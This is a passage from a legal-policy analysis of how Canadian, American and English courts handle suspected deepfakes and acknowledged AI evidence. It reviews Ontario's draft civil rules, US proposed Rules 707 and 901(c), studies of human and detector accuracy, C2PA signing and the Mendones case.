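Now suppose the Crown has used AI to sharpen the attacker's face and has told the defence so. The sharpened version is acknowledged AI evidence, and the judge needs to know whether the software filled in features that the phone did not capture. If it did, the judge could refuse to let the Crown use that version to identify Cole, and look only at the blurry copy Leila received.

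With Dana's phone and the restaurant's footage, the judge could reasonably rely on the video to convict. Without them, the video might be good evidence that Amir was attacked but weak evidence that Cole did it. The judge should then acquit unless Amir can identify Cole convincingly. If the police later found the face-swapping project on Marc's computer, the Crown could charge him with obstructing justice. Leila would have committed no offence, because she believed the video and told the truth about where she got it.

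## The case for new rules of evidence

Under the Council's approach, the forwarded video of the attack on Amir will probably be admitted as evidence whether or not Marc faked it, and the result will depend on how well the judge weighs it. Some lawyers think that stage is too late to deal with a possible fake. Parliament and the provinces wrote the rules on electronic documents when making a convincing fake took skill and money, and the Council's guidance on applying those rules can't change them.

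### Friedman's argument about working systems

Kelly Friedman objects that many deepfakes can easily satisfy the presumption for working systems. She told Mach that a court will admit an item once it finds that the item is technically a photograph, and only then consider how much weight to give it.

This goes too far as a reading of the *Canada Evidence Act*, because the presumption leaves in place the separate authentication requirement in section 31.1. If nobody can say where a video came from or what it shows, and nothing else in the case connects it to the events, a court should refuse to admit it, even if the phone was working properly.

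Friedman's complaint still holds after the correction. Almost anyone who recognises the people or the place in a video can supply the evidence that section 31.1 requires, even if a forger has fooled them. Proof that the phone was working then meets the remaining requirements. The judge does not have to decide at either step whether the event happened. Repealing the presumption would achieve very little, because a phone that stores a deepfake is usually working properly and its owner can easily prove it. To keep out convincing fakes, lawmakers would have to add a new requirement about content.

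The Council's warning about routine operation does not fill this gap, because it mostly affects how much weight an item of evidence is given. A jury may already have watched the item by the time anyone weighs it.

The argument about the presumption is stronger for AI output than for photographs. *AI Evidence in Criminal Justice* (Fritsch, 2025) summarises a roundtable that the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, held with 32 participants, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police officers. Participants worried that courts might extend the presumption of integrity for ordinary electronic records to AI-generated evidence, and so fail to examine systems that produce invalid or biased results. Suppose a program compares the voice on a threatening call with a suspect's voice and reports a 92% match. Even if the computer worked properly and stored the report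 without error, the 92% could be a bad estimate.

*AI at Trial and on Appeal* (Neubauer and Thompson, 2025) explains that in Canadian criminal courts, a party offering evidence based on a novel technology must first prove in a voir dire that the technology is reliable and that the other side can fairly challenge it. Courts have applied this rule to automated voice comparison and cryptocurrency tracing. Neubauer and Thompson add that the court has to know that someone used AI. The *Canada Evidence Act* doesn't require a party to volunteer that information, which is a better argument for new rules than any argument about working phones.

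### Hazlett's argument about speed

Emily Hazlett argues that the risk is "developing much faster than the case law". According to Mach, no reported civil ruling in Canada has dealt with an attempt to use deepfake evidence. Hazlett warns against taking comfort from this, since a successful deepfake goes undetected. In *Mendones*, the California case, the judge became suspicious partly because the people in the videos had so little expression in their voices and faces. A better generator would have removed that clue.

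She is right that no one can learn from reported cases how many fakes have succeeded, but the number may be small. Her point about speed is more persuasive. Judges can develop the law only in cases that parties bring, and Neubauer and Thompson note that these may take years to resolve. Participants in Fritsch's roundtable added that the resulting precedents tend to be narrow, and that the Crown usually has more money to litigate than the accused.

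A rules committee can act before a dispute arises. Ontario's committee has already responded to hallucinations by requiring lawyers to certify that every authority in a factum (a written argument) is authentic. Since September 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26* (2026) has also required them to certify that every quotation from an authority is accurate. Such certificates are useful because anyone can look up the case. There is no similar source for checking a doorbell video, so a certificate that the video is real would depend entirely on the signer's honesty and knowledge.

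### Ontario's proposals of July 2025

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee consists of judges, government lawyers and lawyers in private practice. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Civil Rules Committee* (2021) explains that the committee makes the rules for civil cases, subject to the Attorney General's approval. The committee once had no power to change substantive law, and in *Circosta v. Lilly* the Court of Appeal held that a rule on the admissibility of certain evidence exceeded the committee's authority. The legislature later allowed the committee to make rules on listed subjects even if those rules change substantive law, so that it could respond to new problems faster than the legislature can.

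In July 2025 the committee's subcommittee on AI, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal, asked the profession about four proposals. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) gives their wording:

- A definition described AI as technologies that replicate human intelligence in tasks such as learning, reasoning and understanding language.
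- A party offering evidence that AI had generated, in whole or in part, would have to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and provide evidence that the results were valid and reliable.
- A party could challenge an item as an AI fabrication. If the court found that the trier of fact could reasonably believe the item and that it could reasonably be a fabrication, the court would exclude it unless the party offering it proved that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect.
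- If AI output would count as expert opinion coming from a person, it would have to meet the *Mohan* criteria and also rest on reliable data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Toronto Lawyers' Association questioned whether new evidence rules were needed. In a letter to Lauwers, reported in Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*, it pointed out that the Ontario and federal evidence acts already have safeguards for electronic records. Anna Wong, the association's president, said that people could doctor photographs and videos long before AI and that the law already requires parties to show that such evidence is authentic. She said the association was "not necessarily saying yes or no" but wanted to hear the subcommittee's reasons. A separate working group was also overhauling the province's civil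 rules, and the association was concerned that nobody had explained how the AI rules would fit in.

Wong's argument about doctored photographs has some merit, but "show" overstates what the law requires. As *Martin* illustrates, a party can meet the authentication test with anonymous screenshots and a police officer who recognises the apartment.

The Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supported the challenge procedure and objected mainly to the disclosure rule. An ordinary witness who relied on an AI tool probably could not explain why its results are valid and reliable, so the party would have to hire an expert. The association suggested that courts approve certain programs in advance, or that software sellers obtain an expert's certificate that litigants could reuse in later cases. It also strongly opposed any change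 that would let a party file an AI-written expert report without a human expert to answer for it.

The Law Commission of Ontario backed all four proposals in principle but wanted a different test for suspected fakes. Judges weigh probative value against prejudicial effect to decide whether an item will lead the trier of fact into good reasoning or bad, whereas the problem with a deepfake is that it is false. A recording of a defendant confessing to fraud is extremely probative if real and extremely prejudicial if fake, so a judge can't weigh the two without first deciding whether it is real. The Law Commission proposed instead that the party offering the item should have to show that it is reliable enough to put before the trier of fact, with any necessary limits on its use.

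### The revised draft

Lauwers told Wilbur that after the consultation the subcommittee came back with a "seriously amended set of rules", which the committee has sent to the Attorney General, Doug Downey. Lauwers wrote a summary of the amended rules in October 2026.

For acknowledged AI evidence, a court may require the party offering it to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts (the instructions typed into it), and to supply evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The July 2025 proposal said that a party "shall" provide these details. Giving judges discretion should help with the problem the Bar Association raised about ordinary witnesses, because a judge need not require an expert to explain a translation app when nobody disputes the translation.

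The revised draft also gives priority to two kinds of bias: sampling bias, which arises when the training data does not represent the relevant population, and discrimination of the kind that Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits. The subcommittee had been reluctant to deal with bias, noting in its minutes that bias "can be very difficult to detect". The Law Commission of Ontario replied that this difficulty was no reason to leave bias out of the rules, and seems to have persuaded the subcommittee.

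The wording of a prompt can affect an AI system's answer. Lauwers gives the example of an employment dispute in which someone asks an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues. The answer may be quite different if the person asks about the worker's *lack* of productivity instead, so the other side has good reason to want to see the prompt. But a lawyer's prompts may reveal the strategy of the case, and solicitor-client privilege arguably protects them.

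The draft leaves the matter to the judge. "We're not going to make you disclose your prompts," Lauwers told Wilbur, but he added that a court may refuse to admit the evidence if a party withholds them. This is a reasonable compromise when the AI analysis is a minor part of the case. If the case depends on it, the party has little choice, and may have to decide whether to give up privilege before knowing how the judge will rule. A sensible party will assume that the other side will read every prompt it writes for evidence.

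*E-discovery is changing what lawyers ask and when they ask it* (Wilbur, 2026) sets out the two-stage procedure for unacknowledged AI evidence. Someone who challenges an item must first show, on a balance of probabilities, that it could reasonably have been AI-generated. The party offering the item must then respond with evidence that it is authentic. If the court finds that the item is undisclosed AI-generated material, it presumes the item inadmissible.

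Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026, but the committee does not appear to have published any by early December. The regulation on quotations, which the Attorney General approved in August, has no rule on AI evidence. The process began partly because the courts might be too slow, and it has taken more than sixteen months without producing a rule.

Even when the new rules arrive, they will not cover some of the cases that worry judges most, because a different committee makes the rules for family cases and the civil committee has no authority over criminal trials. Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reports that Justice Jill Presser of the Ontario Superior Court said at a June 2026 webinar that fabricated evidence is becoming a serious problem in family law. Her examples included AI-generated text conversations full of threats. The Ontario Superior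 Court of Justice's *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover civil, family and criminal proceedings and promote transparency about AI, but a parent who forges threats to win custody will not disclose that they used it.

### What the presumption adds

Suppose Nadia, a roofer, sues a homeowner to recover $80,000 for extra work. She has a voicemail in which he approves the work, but he says she cloned his voice with AI. Under existing law, Nadia testifies that she knows his voice and that the message arrived on her phone. The judge admits the voicemail and decides at the end of the trial whether to believe it.

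Under the draft, the homeowner would first have to show that the voicemail could reasonably be AI-generated. He might do this by proving that Nadia had recordings of his voice from earlier calls and that his phone company has no record of a call that day. Nadia would then have to answer with her own evidence, such as her phone company's records. If the judge concluded that she had made the message with AI, the presumption would apply.

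By then the judge has found that the homeowner did not leave the voicemail, so it is not what Nadia says it is, and the presumption adds almost nothing. Under existing law, a judge could exclude the voicemail on that ground and would certainly give it no weight as proof of the homeowner's approval. It might still be useful as proof of what Nadia did, like the forged emails in *Lenihan*, and the draft seems to leave room for that because a presumption can be rebutted.

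The presumption matters more for genuine recordings. Suppose the homeowner did leave the message, and Nadia used an AI tool to remove traffic noise without telling anyone. If the cleaned-up version counts as AI-generated, her genuine evidence is presumptively inadmissible because she did not disclose the tool. This gives people a strong reason to disclose what they have done to a file, but it could also exclude evidence from people who don't know that their phone or editing app uses AI. The Law Commission of Ontario wanted the July 2025 rules to cover enhanced evidence and to require parties to identify what they had enhanced and supply both versions. If the final rules do this, a judge should be ready to accept the original from someone like Nadia, even if she produces it late.

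The bigger change comes earlier, when the other side must respond to the challenger's evidence. At present, a judge deciding whether to admit the voicemail asks only whether there is some evidence that it is genuine, and considers the homeowner's evidence later. How much the draft would change this depends on how strong Nadia's response has to be. If "some evidence" is enough, she can repeat that she knows his voice, but if she has to prove that the message is probably genuine, the threshold will be much higher than it is now.

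The challenger's test may also be too easy to meet. The homeowner only has to prove it probable that the message *could* reasonably be a fake. As voice cloning improves, that will be true of nearly every short voicemail. A court that read the words literally might accept evidence that cloning software is cheap and good, which is the kind of general argument that failed in *Medow*. Judges can avoid this by requiring evidence about the particular item, and the drafters would do well to add that requirement to the text.

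Lauwers also told the June webinar that, according to academic research, deepfakes influence people even after they learn that the material is fake. He therefore suggested that neither the trial judge nor the fact-finder should rule on whether an item is fake, and that someone else should probably do so before the trial judge sees it. Law Times also quotes him describing the challenge procedure as "a bit of a flip on onus", meaning the burden of proof moves from one side to the other. A separate judge would protect trials without juries in a way the Council's advice can't, although a small courthouse may not have a second judge available.

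### The American proposals

Ontario's 2025 proposals closely resemble work by Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired US federal judge. Their 2025 paper, *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, describes two rules they urged on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the evidence rules for US federal courts. The first would require a party offering acknowledged AI evidence to describe the software and its training data and show that they produced valid and reliable results in the case. The second would require a party challenging a suspected deepfake to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the item. The party offering the item would then have to prove that its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect.

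Grossman and Grimm are particularly concerned about juries. Under the ordinary American rule, if there is enough evidence for a jury to find a video genuine, the judge lets the jury see it and decide. If the video is fake, the jurors have to work that out after watching it. The proposed rule would let the judge keep the video from them, but uses the same balancing test that the Law Commission criticised in Ontario.

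The advisory committee's proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, covers machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the reliability standards for experts in Rule 702, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding the expert standards by submitting a machine's output without a witness to defend it. It would not address fake videos offered as real.

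The committee also drafted Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A challenger would need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item, and the party offering it would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. This is a better design than either Ontario's first proposal or the summary of its second, because the challenger must do more than show that fabrication is possible, and the other side then has to address only whether the item is real. In 2025 the committee held this draft in reserve, partly because so few deepfakes had turned up in court.

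Neither rule was in force in late 2026. Comments on Rule 707 closed in February 2026, and under the usual federal timetable it could take effect no earlier than December 2027. American judges, much like Canadian judges, are therefore applying old authentication rules to deepfake claims.

### Criminal trials

Ontario's committee can't change the law for criminal trials, where most deepfake claims in Canadian courts have arisen. Parliament would have to amend the *Canada Evidence Act* to do that. The Law Commission of Ontario told the subcommittee that the subcommittee's civil rules would be an important foundation for equivalent criminal rules, but didn't say what the criminal rules should contain. The Commission planned to make recommendations for criminal justice in a final report due in early 2026.

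Participants in the roundtable suggested treating AI evidence as a distinct class with its own disclosure rules, and wanted courts to deal with it early in a case. They said that "disclosure" of an AI system could mean anything from a product name to its source code, training data and test results, so a general duty to disclose might produce years of argument about what to hand over. They favoured strict requirements on admissibility, the burden of proof and bias. Fritsch presents these as the participants' views, which do not bind the Law Commission.

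They also discussed whether the Crown and the defence should face different standards. A good argument for this is that an accused person with a genuine alibi video may be unable to afford an expert, and wrongly excluding the video could put an innocent person in prison. Canadian law already makes a similar distinction. Under *R. v. Seaboyer*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, a judge may exclude defence evidence for prejudice only when the prejudice substantially outweighs the probative value, which is a more lenient test than the Crown has to meet.

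An American murder trial shows that rules on AI evidence can work against an accused. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's video. The judge excluded it after finding that the software had added detail not in the original. The decision was sound, and it supports the argument that no new rules are needed, because the judge used a roughly century-old test for novel scientific evidence, though everyone in the case knew that the defence had used AI.

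### The UK report on witnesses and experts

Under the evidence guidance, judges should ask whether AI helped to write an affidavit. In England and Wales, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, would have witnesses address this without being asked. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes the group's final report. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had neither written nor influenced the substance of their statement. An expert would declare any use of AI, so that the court and the other side could test the expert's work properly.

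The group rejected most other restrictions. It opposed a general duty to declare the use of AI in court documents, saw no need for parties to seek permission before using it, and recommended no new rules for statements that a legal representative prepares and signs. Judges can start on some of this before the rules change. So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that a judge has already told experts to be open about using AI.

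The distinction between evidence and argument makes sense. A judge can check an argument that AI has improved against the law, but if AI adds a detail to a witness's account, even the witness may later take it for a memory. A declaration makes people think about this as they write, and takes almost no effort. The word "influenced" will be difficult to apply. A witness who asks a chatbot to put events in order may honestly believe that it influenced only the style, even if the new order suggests that one event caused another.

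These declarations would do little about deepfakes, since anyone willing to forge a recording would also sign a false form. They would help with the larger number of honest people who don't realise that their use of AI matters, and Canadian courts could adopt them without changing the rules on authentication.

### Cost, delay and genuine evidence

Lawyers who prefer existing law object that someone has to pay for any tougher test. Much of the support for this objection comes from people who want new rules. The Law Commission of Ontario warned that better-funded parties might get evidence excluded simply because their opponents could not afford to defend it. Even if Nadia's voicemail is real, the homeowner's lawyer can still challenge it, and an expert's report might cost a good part of what the homeowner owes her, so she may settle for half the debt.

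There is also no cheap test that would save her the expense. Loriggio reports that Grossman is helping to build a free detector in which several algorithms vote on whether AI made an item, but the two-year project is not quite halfway done. The Ontario Bar Association's idea of reusable certificates could lower the cost of evidence that is acknowledged to involve AI, provided that someone renews the certificates as the software changes. They would not help with a suspected deepfake, because the party offering the item denies that anyone used AI.

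The Law Commission's remedy was a rule telling courts to consider the effect on access to justice. The rule might lead a judge to accept Nadia's phone records in place of an expert, but it would not provide money for one if she needed it.

Delay is harder to assess. A challenge adds a hearing, and the parties need time beforehand to collect files and perhaps examine devices. Kathryn Manning, a litigator on the AI subcommittee, says Ontario's wider reform of civil procedure would already require parties to do more of their work on documents early in a case. Early challenges would fit that timetable and might prevent a long adjournment mid-trial. But Wilbur reports that the same reform would cut oral questioning before trial to about three hours in most cases, leaving less time to ask a witness how a recording was made.

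*State v. Amyda*, the Iowa case in which the victim could testify only that she recognized what the video showed, is the best test of whether a tougher rule would be unfair. The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. Brown reports that the Iowa Supreme Court refused to require such a witness. That requirement would exclude genuine recordings of crimes where the only people present were the offender and an unconscious victim.

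Draft Rule 901(c) would not have had that effect in *Amyda*, because the defendant had no evidence that anyone had fabricated the video. Under the looser wording in Ontario's summary, he might have forced the prosecution to respond just by showing that such a video could be AI-generated. The prosecution would then have relied on her testimony, and the outcome would have depended on how much proof the judge demanded.

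Existing law is also expensive for some people with little money. When a court admits a fake on one witness's word, the person it depicts has to pay an expert to discredit it, and the Law Commission of Ontario notes that people without resources may be unable to contest AI evidence even when they have good reason to. A tougher rule would move some of that cost to the party offering the recording. This is fair when the challenger has produced real evidence of fabrication. Without such evidence, the rule would let a rich defendant make a poor claimant pay to prove that an ordinary voicemail is genuine. An Ontario judge can order a party who raises a groundless challenge to pay the other side's costs, but Nadia would have to pay her expert first.

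## Can fakes be recognised, and how often do they reach court?

Lawyers on both sides of the argument about new rules have mostly had to assume the facts they rely on. If judges and jurors could recognise fakes, either unaided or with software, the Council's guidance would probably be enough. If they can't, the case for new rules depends largely on how many fakes parties offer as evidence and whether a warning can undo the effect of one. A tougher rule makes much more sense if people often forge voicemails than if nearly everyone in Nadia's position is telling the truth.

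### What people can see and hear

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a mixture of genuine and AI-made items and ask them to label each one. The overall score can mislead, because a person who calls everything genuine gets half of an even mixture right. A more useful measure compares how often people call fakes fake with how often they call genuine items fake. If the two rates are the same, people can't tell fakes from genuine items.

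Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of 56 papers, which found that people's accuracy at recognising fakes was near chance. *As Good as a Coin Toss* describes a larger test, in which 1,276 people classified images, audio and video in a layout that imitated a news feed and got 51.2% right. They did slightly better on video with sound (54.5%) than on still images (49.4%), and older people did worse than younger ones. People who said they were highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, about the same as those who were unfamiliar with them, so a judge shouldn't expect reading about deepfakes to help much in recognising them.

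Shykula and colleagues used newer generators, seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026, to make fakes matching 271 real clips of one person speaking, for example at a press briefing or in a studio interview. An estimated 118 student volunteers watched five-second clips without sound and could replay each one up to ten times. They recognised 52.6% of the fakes and called only 24% of the genuine clips fake, so they could tell the difference to some extent. The paper's description of the 52.6% as near chance is therefore a little harsh.

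Detection rates varied widely by generator. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine but 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. When LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, generated clips from the first frame of a real video, volunteers caught only 25.2% of them, almost exactly the rate at which they doubted real footage.

The closest evidence for Nadia's voicemail is from Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They cloned the voices of 220 people, using two recordings of each and a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. One group of 300 listeners labelled single clips as real or AI-generated, and recognised 60.8% of the clones. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were the same person. They judged a real clip and a clone of the same speaker to be the same person about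 80% of the time, but seldom did so for two real people with similar voices.

So a witness who testifies "that's his voice" may be right about whose voice it is and still have heard an AI clone. The listeners in this experiment did not know the speakers, and someone who has talked with the homeowner for months might do better. Listeners also did better with longer clips, so a short voicemail may be harder to judge. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners did not rate clones as more human than real voices, whereas people sometimes rate AI-made faces as more human than real ones.

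Knowing a person's face doesn't seem to help people spot a fake photograph. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT produce pictures of 100 celebrities and asked 115 people to tell them from real photographs. They got 52% right. The better they knew a celebrity's face, the more readily they accepted a real photograph, but they became no better at rejecting fakes. In another experiment, 127 people saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real. The share of fakes recognised rose from 32% to 56%.

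This is awkward for courts, which often authenticate a recording through someone who recognises the person in it. The experiment tested familiarity with a celebrity's face, which is narrower than the victim's recognition of the bedroom, clothing and tattoo in *Amyda*. It also gives some support to the Council's advice to preserve original files, since material known to be genuine helped people more than familiarity did.

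The video company Runway had 1,043 people judge clips from its Gen-4.5 generator mixed with real footage. Only 99 got at least 15 out of 20 right. Runway has a commercial interest in showing that its videos are convincing, but its results are close to those of the academic studies. In the table, the difference between the two percentages in each row shows how well people could tell fakes from genuine items.

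| Study | Material | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | Images, audio and video | 38.8% | 35.4% |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrity photographs, no comparison pictures | 32% | 30% |
| Runway | Short videos | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent videos of a person speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 60.8% | 32.6% |

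Training helps people spot fake faces, but only a little. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of practice at finding flaws such as a badly drawn hairline or a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Ordinary participants who had the training spotted 51% of the fake faces, against 31% for a group without it. This only raised their performance from below chance to chance. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, spotted 64% with training and 41% without.

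University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a report by 20 American experts that calls for special training for judges and jurors. Training in asking for the original file should stay useful longer than training in spotting odd teeth, which will be out of date as soon as generators stop drawing them.

The most encouraging results involve simpler fakes. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people on face-swapped videos. Individuals were right 74% of the time on YouTube clips and 78% on phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home. Combining each video's ratings (about six on average), with extra weight for the more accurate raters, raised these scores to 89% and 93%.

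That result may not carry over to juries, even though they also combine several people's opinions. These raters answered alone, whereas jurors talk to each other, and one confident juror can lead the rest into the same mistake. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked out the synthetic clips when they compared real and synthetic ones in pairs, but a court seldom has a genuine clip to put beside the disputed one.

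The experiments strongly support the Council's warning that judges should not rely on their own eyes. They also weaken the case for leaving a disputed video to the jury, which is what a low threshold for admission usually does. But a judge who holds a special hearing before trial can't spot a fake by eye any better than a jury can, so a new rule would help only if it brought other evidence into that hearing, such as phone records or the original device.

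### Detectors in the laboratory and outside it

Detectors usually give each file a suspicion score. Researchers often measure how well these scores work using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent academic detectors on their new videos. The detectors scored between 44.0 and 69.7, down from between 75.6 and 94.3 on an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces. The detector that had scored 94.3 fell to 49.8. Some detectors did much worse than guessing on videos from particular generators. One scored 13.6 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the real people as more likely to be fake than the artificial ones.

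Part of the explanation is that all nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on videos from a single recent generator. It then scored at least 93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but it did not improve on a fourth, Kling. Retraining on a different generator lowered its average score. Retraining can therefore help detectors recognise newer fakes, but a judge has no easy way to know whether a particular detector works on the program a forger used, because the forger won't disclose which program it was.

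Commercial deepfake detectors do better than most free ones, but a well-adjusted free detector can come close. A common test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, on this test and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that three open-source models had scored between 61% and 69%, and the best commercial detector 82%. Castaneda and colleagues then got 81% from a simple free method by adjusting its settings.

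*VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that commercial products were markedly less accurate on this material than their sellers advertised. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that some commercial tools were notably weaker than others at detecting political deepfakes. An expert who tells a court that "a leading detector" cleared a video should therefore say which detector and what material its developers tested it on.

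Ordinary handling of a file also makes detectors less reliable. *VendorBench-100* points to studies in which image detectors lost accuracy after someone recompressed or resized the pictures. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors. A forwarded video like Leila's is therefore hard for detectors to classify, even if nobody has tried to fool them. A forger can also make small, deliberate alterations that cause a good detector to fail.

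Postiglione and colleagues began their research after an American judge asked for a demonstration. The judge sent them a real video of himself chopping wood, and they replaced his face with the faces of two volunteers. The detectors they tried failed to identify the fakes. The camera moved, the axe sometimes hid the face, and the face was often small. In the full study, 95 detectors averaged only 54% on the phone recordings, while individual people scored 78% on them. The detectors' errors were mostly genuine videos flagged as fake, which would help someone falsely claim that a real video was faked. People more often made the opposite mistake of accepting fakes.

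Because people and software made different mistakes, combining them removed the most confident errors. That may not work for the best fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) started with 16,038 generated videos and found 633 that all five reviewers labelled as real. On those 633 videos, the detectors' rankings were close to random. The detectors caught few of the fakes when set to flag no more than 5% of genuine videos.

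Chatbots are even worse at recognising fakes. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora generator in 78% to 95% of prompts when the videos had no watermark. A self-represented litigant could easily mistake a chatbot's answer for the result of a forensic test.

The digital forensics expert Simon Lavallée told National Magazine (*How do you cross-examine an algorithm?*) that specialists can still spot the anomalies in AI-made images, but predicted that "in a year, we won't". That is one person's forecast, but the detector results give some reason to take it seriously.

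These tests support both the Council's view that a detector's output should not settle whether an item is real and the objection that a stricter threshold would be expensive for honest parties.

### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags as fake. In an invented example, parties offer 10,000 recordings and images, of which 2% are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine items would flag 180 fakes and 980 genuine items.

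Suppose a detector checks 10,000 items, of which 200 are fake, and classifies 90% of both the fake and the genuine items correctly. It flags 180 fakes and 980 genuine items, so only about 16% of the items it flags are fake. A judge who hears that the software is "90% accurate" might wrongly think that a flagged video is 90% likely to be fake.

The detector clears 8,820 genuine items and misses 20 fakes, so 99.8% of the items it clears are genuine. That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because 98% of all the exhibits were genuine before anyone ran the software.

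Detectors are more useful when there is another reason to suspect an exhibit. Suppose a court uses the same detector only on 1,000 seriously disputed exhibits, 30% of which are fake. It would flag 270 fakes and 70 genuine items, so about 79% of the flagged items would be fake. This fits the Council's suggestion that detectors may be useful for screening if the court also looks at the item's history. The detector would be less useful if most disputes came from people falsely calling genuine recordings fake, because few of the disputed exhibits would be fake.

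In this example, if a detector flagging an item were enough to make the other side prove it authentic, 980 people with genuine evidence would have to defend it so that the court could examine 180 fakes. Any new rule should therefore require the challenger to offer more than a detector's report.

### Signed records of where a file came from

Another approach is to record a file's origin when someone creates it. The best-known standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A compatible camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The camera then uses a secret digital key to sign the hash, along with details such as the time and the device. Compatible editing programs can add their own signed entries describing each change. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the record is intact and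 belongs to the file.

A signed record would resolve many ordinary disputes. If Nadia cleaned up a recording, the record could show when she did it and with which program, and the original would be easy to identify. But the signature, like ordinary metadata, does not show that the scene was real.

Most files that reach court have no such record, so its absence means very little. Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, reports Maura Grossman's view that a standard built into every phone and camera will take years to arrive. Grossman is also wary of watermarks, the marks an AI generator puts in its output to identify it. People can remove these marks from fakes, or cast doubt on genuine files by adding them.

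Relying on signed files could also be unfair. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in Starling Lab (2026), suggests that if some people own $9,000 cameras that sign their files and everyone else has an ordinary phone, courts might doubt genuine evidence from people from poorer backgrounds because it lacks a signature. These people already have more trouble getting courts to believe them.

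Judges can already use a signed record as evidence of a file's integrity, so courts don't need a new rule to benefit from the technology. A rule that treated unsigned files as suspect would do harm while so few devices can sign files.

### The Canadian tool

Grossman is trying to build a free detector for courts through a research network at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, with money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program. Wilbur reports that Grossman directs the network with Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto. They want the tool to serve judges, court clerks and people without lawyers. Grossman does not expect it to stop the most sophisticated criminals, but she hopes it could help a family court judge decide whether someone has fabricated or altered "a simple recording".

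The team is collecting real documents and images and pairing each with a closely matched fake, so that the software learns the signs of forgery and not irrelevant differences between the real and fake items. The team plans to cover text and images first and audio later, and to hold contests in which outsiders try to get forged material past the software.

With each result, the tool is also meant to give a confidence score and reasons, such as a strange shadow, an inconsistent fabric texture, or a time stamp that doesn't fit the device. The reasons are useful because a party can challenge them. If the tool flags a shadow, a witness may be able to point to the street light that caused it. But a detailed explanation may also convince people of a wrong result, and the confidence score will mean little unless the team tests it on the kinds of files that courts receive.

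The tool's open-source design is a clear advantage over commercial detectors because a defence expert can inspect the method without a fight over trade secrets. But a forger can also use the tool to test a fake before submitting it. The tool is unfinished and has not yet helped in a real dispute, so neither the Council nor a rules committee can base plans on it.

### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

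The best-documented deepfake in a civil case comes from California, where Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, were suing over housing. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* explains that they asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. They attached videos, photographs and messages as evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County Superior Court suspected that AI had made or altered nine of the exhibits. Berman, writing for the e-discovery organisation EDRM, quotes her ruling at length.

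The plaintiffs presented two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, as testimony from a woman named Geri Haas. Her face had little expression and the footage seemed to loop. The plaintiffs had also filed exhibit 36, an apparently genuine video of Haas, and the judge compared the three. The accent, rhythm, gestures and word choice differed, and in the suspect videos the mouth did not match the speech. The judge concluded that the person in those videos was not the person in exhibit 36.

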